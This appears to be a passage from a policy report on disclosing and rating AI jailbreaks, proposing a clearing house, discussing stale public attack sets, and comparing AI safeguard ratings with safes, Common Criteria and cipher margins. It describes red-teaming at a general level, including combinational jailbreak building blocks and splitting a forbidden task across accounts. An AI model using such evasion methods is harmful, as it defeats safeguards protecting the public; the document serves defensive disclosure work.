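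Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says such a programme doesn't suit jailbreaks because they take too long to fix, and it relies instead on reports made inside its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens to the report. Google also has a separate legal form, but doesn't guarantee that it will act on a submission. Neither option lets a researcher explain how a universal jailbreak works, which Google's staff would need to know to fix it. Google would benefit from having that information even if the fix took a year.

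OpenAI's programme for ordinary security flaws shows that a company can be more open. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report about private data leaking between users. OpenAI gave the report the highest priority, paid $2,000 for it and marked it as resolved, and the report then became public. A data leak is easier to publish safely because, unlike many jailbreaks, it has a definite fix.

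Researchers outside these programmes also take a personal risk. Testing for dangerous answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and the legal protection companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share details of weaknesses under an agreement the Forum arranged. This could solve much of the problem of jailbreaks that work on several models, but outsiders don't know how often members use the agreement, and independent researchers can't use it to send a report to all the members.

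### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle reports of jailbreaks as CERT/CC handles reports of software vulnerabilities. It would accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it had checked. Its staff would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with help from specialists in subjects such as biology, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

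The developers would then have a limited time to make repairs. Afterwards the clearing house would help the researcher publish and would pay them a bounty from a developer-funded pool. It would also release figures on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long each model takes to repair. The repair times would be valuable because developers now publish almost none.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. Researchers who use it don't have to find the right contact at each company, but developers can still ignore the reports.

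A collection of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing. The clearing house could limit the damage by deleting prompts once developers had confirmed a repair, but then it couldn't rerun them on the next model. Ransbotham and colleagues discuss a related worry that economists raised about software markets: a company that sells protection to subscribers gains if flaws leak to attackers, because non-subscribers then have more reason to pay. A non-profit with no subscribers would avoid that incentive, but if it depended on developers for money, it might be tempted to judge their failures leniently.

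The companies with the weakest safeguards also have the least reason to join. A law could require every large developer to accept reports and respond within a set time, without specifying how to fix the problem. Gleave has an interest in the proposal because FAR.AI's work is finding jailbreaks, but it addresses a real problem. A researcher with a chemical-weapons jailbreak that works on five models may now have to find five contacts, file two applications and consult a lawyer to report it.

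Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask developers to act without waiting for a new organisation. Companies could limit secrecy agreements to prompts and harmful outputs, publish their grading scales, and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They could also allow participants to warn governments and other affected developers. These changes would require few resources. Anthropic and its partners had already published their draft severity scale for hacking, although a common scale does not make secrecy agreements less restrictive.

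### Why public attack sets go stale

Publishing attacks affects tests as well as attackers. When a research group publishes 1,000 jailbreak prompts, other teams can repeat its experiment and find mistakes in it. Developers can also train their models and classifiers on the same prompts. The next model then scores better on those prompts even if it is no better at resisting a new attack.

A tester can measure how much a developer fits safeguards to published attacks by publishing a random half of the attacks and keeping the other half secret. Suppose both halves succeed 20% of the time at first, and a year later the public half succeeds 1% of the time and the secret half 15%. The safeguards have improved by about five percentage points in general, and most of the 19-point fall on the public half comes from fitting the published examples. Testing with only the public half would make the safeguards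 look much stronger than they are.

However, testers can't easily keep attacks secret from the developer under test. Timm and colleagues ran every prompt through the companies' ordinary paid services, so the prompts passed through the companies' systems. FAR.AI also gave the companies an unredacted report before publication to help them improve their security. This was responsible, and it meant the companies could fix real weaknesses, but it also means that withholding the attacks from the public won't keep them new to the companies for the next edition.

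FAR.AI could make an almost unlimited number of new combinations from its 67 building blocks. A developer that had learned to recognise the blocks might stop the new combinations too, which would give real protection against attackers who use the same blocks. But stopping them would reveal little about how well the safeguards would work against attackers who invent their own. The leaderboard will therefore need new attack mechanisms as well as new wording, and the work of finding them will need funding.

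When a company keeps its test attacks secret, readers can't tell whether they were any good. The company might report that only 0.1% of its 5,000 private attacks succeeded, but the set could contain thousands of variations on a trick from 2023. The company could also choose the set after seeing the results without outsiders knowing.

### Delay, vetting and independent checks

Delaying publication makes sense for jailbreaks that a developer can repair. The length of the delay should depend on the repair and on how many other models are affected. It also needs an end date, because secrecy loses its value if somebody else finds the same technique. If the chance of rediscovery were 5% a month, it would reach about 14% after three months and 46% after a year. Nobody has measured the real rate for jailbreaks, but a clearing house that received reports of the same technique from several people could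 begin to estimate it.

Some attack techniques will still work, in altered form, after any reasonable delay in publication. When such a technique gets a model to help with hacking, researchers could describe the general mechanism and withhold the working prompt. For help with biological weapons, even the mechanism may be too useful to attackers, and the public version might have to include only the model, the severity, and the dates the attack was reported and fixed.

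Vetted access lets a limited group see details withheld from the public. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers, who must give their name, organisation and intended use. These readers can look for mistakes that the public can't see. But accepting only "established" researchers may exclude the kind of independent tester who finds unusual attacks, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If every reader independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 readers and 63% with 200.

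Most people who need to trust a result don't need to see the attacks, so independent verification can limit how many people see them. The developer would state a claim, for example that no attack in a certain class works on more than 5% of requests. A verifier would choose attacks the developer hadn't seen, run them on the released version, and have a second organisation check a sample of the model's answers. The verifier would publish the number of attacks, how it chose them, the budget and every result, including failed runs. Government institutes already have the skills and secure facilities to do this.

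The public would then have to trust the verifier, which is easier if the verifier doesn't depend on the company it is checking. FAR.AI, for example, tests models before release for developers including OpenAI and also ranks OpenAI's models in public. There is no evidence that working for developers has influenced its scores, but a developer could threaten to hire another tester. Paying verifiers from a common fund, and letting a regulator assign them, would remove that threat. Two verifiers could also attack the same model without seeing each other's methods. If one found a universal jailbreak in a day and the other found nothing in a month, readers would learn how much the result depended on the tester, even if neither published a prompt.

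## How safes, certified products and ciphers are rated

Testers in other fields have long rated protection against intelligent attackers. They rate a safe in minutes, a smartcard in points, and a cipher by its margin over the best published attack. All three ratings are forms of effort margin, and customers rely on them. For example, insurers may require a rated safe before covering its contents, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*.

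### Minutes of work on a safe

ULSE, the standards arm of the product-testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30 in its *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). TL stands for "tool", and the number is how many minutes of work the safe must withstand.

Two people attack the safe with a listed set of tools. For TL-15, these are common mechanical and electrical hand tools, and the safe fails if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. For TL-30, the testers get twice as long and can also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. They also have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand, according to Safe and Vault Store, a dealer. This is equivalent to grey-box access. The clock runs only while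 a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take longer than the rated time.

An owner can compare the rating with how long help takes to arrive. If guards respond to an alarm in 20 minutes, a TL-30 safe has a margin of at least 10 minutes, while a TL-15 safe may fall 5 minutes short.

That calculation holds only for burglars who attack the front with the listed tools and are no more skilled than the testers. UL (2009) also lists classes for stronger attacks, up to TXTL-60X6, for safes that resist tools, torches and explosives on all six sides for 60 minutes. A buyer can't learn from a TL-30 label how long the safe would resist a torch, but can at least see that the test didn't include torches.

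### Points for a certified product

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating products such as smartcards and firewalls. Its manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM), uses a score called attack potential, which is higher for more demanding attacks. The score is the total of the points for five factors, which EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists as elapsed time, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. An attack that takes less than a week gets 1 point for time, while one that takes over six months gets 19.

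Smartcard evaluators give one score for finding an attack and another for using it, then add them. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) explains that the two scores can differ greatly once somebody publishes an attack script online. The invented example below uses point values from a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, and leaves out access and equipment.

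| Factor | Finding the attack | Using it without a script | Using a published script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over four months: 6 | Over four months: 10 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts: 7 | Multiple experts: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Subtotal | 13 | 16 | 3 |

The attack scores 29 points if every use takes experts months, but only 16 if a script does the work. Even 16 overstates the card's resistance, because only 3 of those points apply to people who use the attack after someone else has discovered it. Jailbreaks have the same problem, and a single figure for how hard one is to find doesn't show how easily others can then use it.

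A certificate covers attackers up to a stated level. Evaluators need not test beyond that level, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). Under the same note, they should repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between the first search and the final report.

### Rounds and bits for a cipher

AES is the most widely used cipher in which both parties share a key. One version, AES-128, scrambles data in ten repeated steps called rounds. Cryptographers estimate its strength partly by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Apart from methods barely faster than trying every key, published attacks work on at most seven rounds, which leaves a margin of three.

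Even the seven-round attack is far from practical. It requires the attacker to get 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages per second. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that its model Mythos Preview had made this kind of attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the margin was still three rounds.

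The number of unbroken rounds can therefore stay the same even when attacks improve a lot. The same work gives the example of LEA, a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Only the new attack is usable, but both leave a margin of 11 rounds.

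Cryptographers also measure the work an attack takes, in bits. Breaking a cipher with n bits of security takes about 2^n steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. They can use this unit to compare very different systems. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit key for RSA, an older system that protects much of the internet, gives about 74 bits of security. RSA keys have to be long because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key.

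### Whether AI safeguards meet the same conditions

These ratings are usable because they meet four conditions, at least approximately.

| Condition | Safes | Common Criteria | Ciphers | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known range of attacks | Listed tools | Attacks agreed for each technology | Open research record | Partial lists, which attackers can go beyond cheaply |
| Shared unit | Minutes | Points | Rounds and bits | None |
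| Independent testers | Yes | Yes | Any researcher | A few, often dependent on the developer for access |
| Product stays the same | Yes | Smartcards mostly; connected devices often not | Yes | No |

FAR.AI's 67 building blocks come closest to a list of tools for attacking AI safeguards. But a burglar has to buy, carry and use a torch to go beyond the TL-30 list, while an attacker needs only a new idea to go beyond FAR.AI's, and others can copy that idea for free. AI safeguards also lack an open research record like the one for AES, because developers often report the hours their testers spent without describing the attacks that failed.

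The lack of a shared unit looks easier to fix. AI testers report hours, dollars, computing operations and success rates, with no agreed way to convert one into another. In Common Criteria, a similar problem was settled by convention. Its general scale gives up to 11 points for inside knowledge and 19 for more than six months of work.

On that scale, the AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would score at most 1 point for time, because finding one often took hours, and 8 for the use of multiple experts. If the policy wording and classifier verdicts count as critical inside knowledge, they add another 11, for a total of 20 before points for access and equipment. If the same team could have succeeded as quickly without that information, the total is only 9. Scoring the jailbreaks this way would make the result easier to compare with others, but somebody would still have to test whether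 the team needed the inside information.

Independent testers also examine AI models, but they often depend on the developer for access. A safe tester, by contrast, can buy a safe, and anyone can download the AES specification.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because AI developers often change their models and classifiers within weeks, while a safe's door has the same thickness years after the test. GlobalPlatform lists related problems for connected devices, noting that manufacturers often patch them regularly and that existing methods do not really consider attacks made of several parts. Splitting a forbidden task across several accounts is one such attack.

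Cipher designers can also increase their safety margin by a known amount. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key multiplies the work of trying every key by 2^128. An AI developer can lower a classifier's threshold, but nobody knows how many hours that adds for an attacker.

### How AI moved the margins in 2026

A safety margin can shrink even when it is measured in a good unit. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, with help from AI agents. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had used Claude to factor an 896-bit number sixteen days later.

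The second record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, that is roughly $530,000. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found cheaper ways to attack 1024-bit keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

None of this made 2048-bit keys breakable on ordinary computers. By the usual estimate, such a key has about 112 bits of security, 38 more than the 862-bit number, so breaking it would take roughly 275 billion times as much work. Because both are measured in bits of security, a bank can see that the record has moved and how much margin remains, provided nobody has a much better method.

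There is less reason to trust newer systems, because they have been studied for less time. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and a candidate to become a new standard. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack cut the estimated work to break HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of 67 million. For the largest version, the estimate fell from 2^288 to 2^182 steps, according to The Hacker News (2026), which is still far more than any computer can perform. Restoring HAWK's original security would have required doubling the size of its keys, and its designers withdrew it.

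On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards that the US standards agency NIST chose to replace RSA and similar systems, are based on lattices. The main result is an attack that would run on future quantum computers. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had believed.

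A panel of cryptographers had received the work two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. The speed-up grows with the size of each component, but the standards increase security by adding components of a fixed size. The panel still expects the attack to improve. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concluded that the standards are not broken.

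Anthropic had found no better attack on mainstream "unstructured" lattice systems, and the panel also counted this, along with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence of their security. The failure was informative partly because the same research had produced a new attack on a related target. The panel asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. AI developers could report the same things about their red teaming.

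### How standards bodies responded

NIST already had a timetable for replacing older systems such as RSA. In October it set federal milestones for 2030 and 2031 and said it would disallow the vulnerable systems after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards but urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), NIST also plans to bring the deadlines forward.

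The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for classified US systems, also told the operators of those systems to speed up their upgrades. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where operators can't upgrade yet. The lattice panel recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining systems based on different mathematics, and making each quick to replace. These responses are based on the assumption that any single margin may shrink, so organisations need spare strength and a way to change ciphers.

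The NSA's warning also covered unpublished work. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the danger was not immediate and withheld their methods. The weaknesses "have always existed", so the margins calculated from published attacks were too large for some systems. Withholding the methods may be wise, for the same reasons given against publishing jailbreaks, but without them outsiders cannot calculate the true margin for the affected systems.

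### Whether AI ratings could mature

One view is that AI testing is simply new. The smartcard industry also had to decide what a good test was, and slides from the 2012 smartcard conference CARDIS describe agreeing on "what attacks to try" and how to interpret the results as some of the industry's most important work. Experts in other technologies have since adapted the general Common Criteria method in similar ways. On this view, AI needs an agreed catalogue of attacks, a scoring convention and regular updates, and the price-based ratings of AI models are a first attempt.

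The opposing view is that there is no fixed list of tools for attacking a model through language, so any rating will be unstable. The 2011 safe standard is still active because steel and power saws change slowly, but a catalogue of jailbreaks can become outdated in months.

The second view is right about lasting ratings, but it doesn't rule out short-lived ones. A TL-15 label doesn't mean that a safe can resist every burglar, and an AI rating could be limited in a similar way, by stating the version tested, the methods, the attacker's budget and an expiry date a few weeks away. It would still be weaker than a safe's rating, because a single new jailbreak could invalidate it before it expired.

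Researchers could test how informative such ratings are by rating ten models with a fixed catalogue, then giving new teams a month to break each one by any method. If higher-rated models consistently took longer to break, the catalogue would be measuring something that carries over to unfamiliar attacks. An early reason for doubt is that FAR.AI got a clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the AI Security Institute's experts had repeatedly broken within hours.
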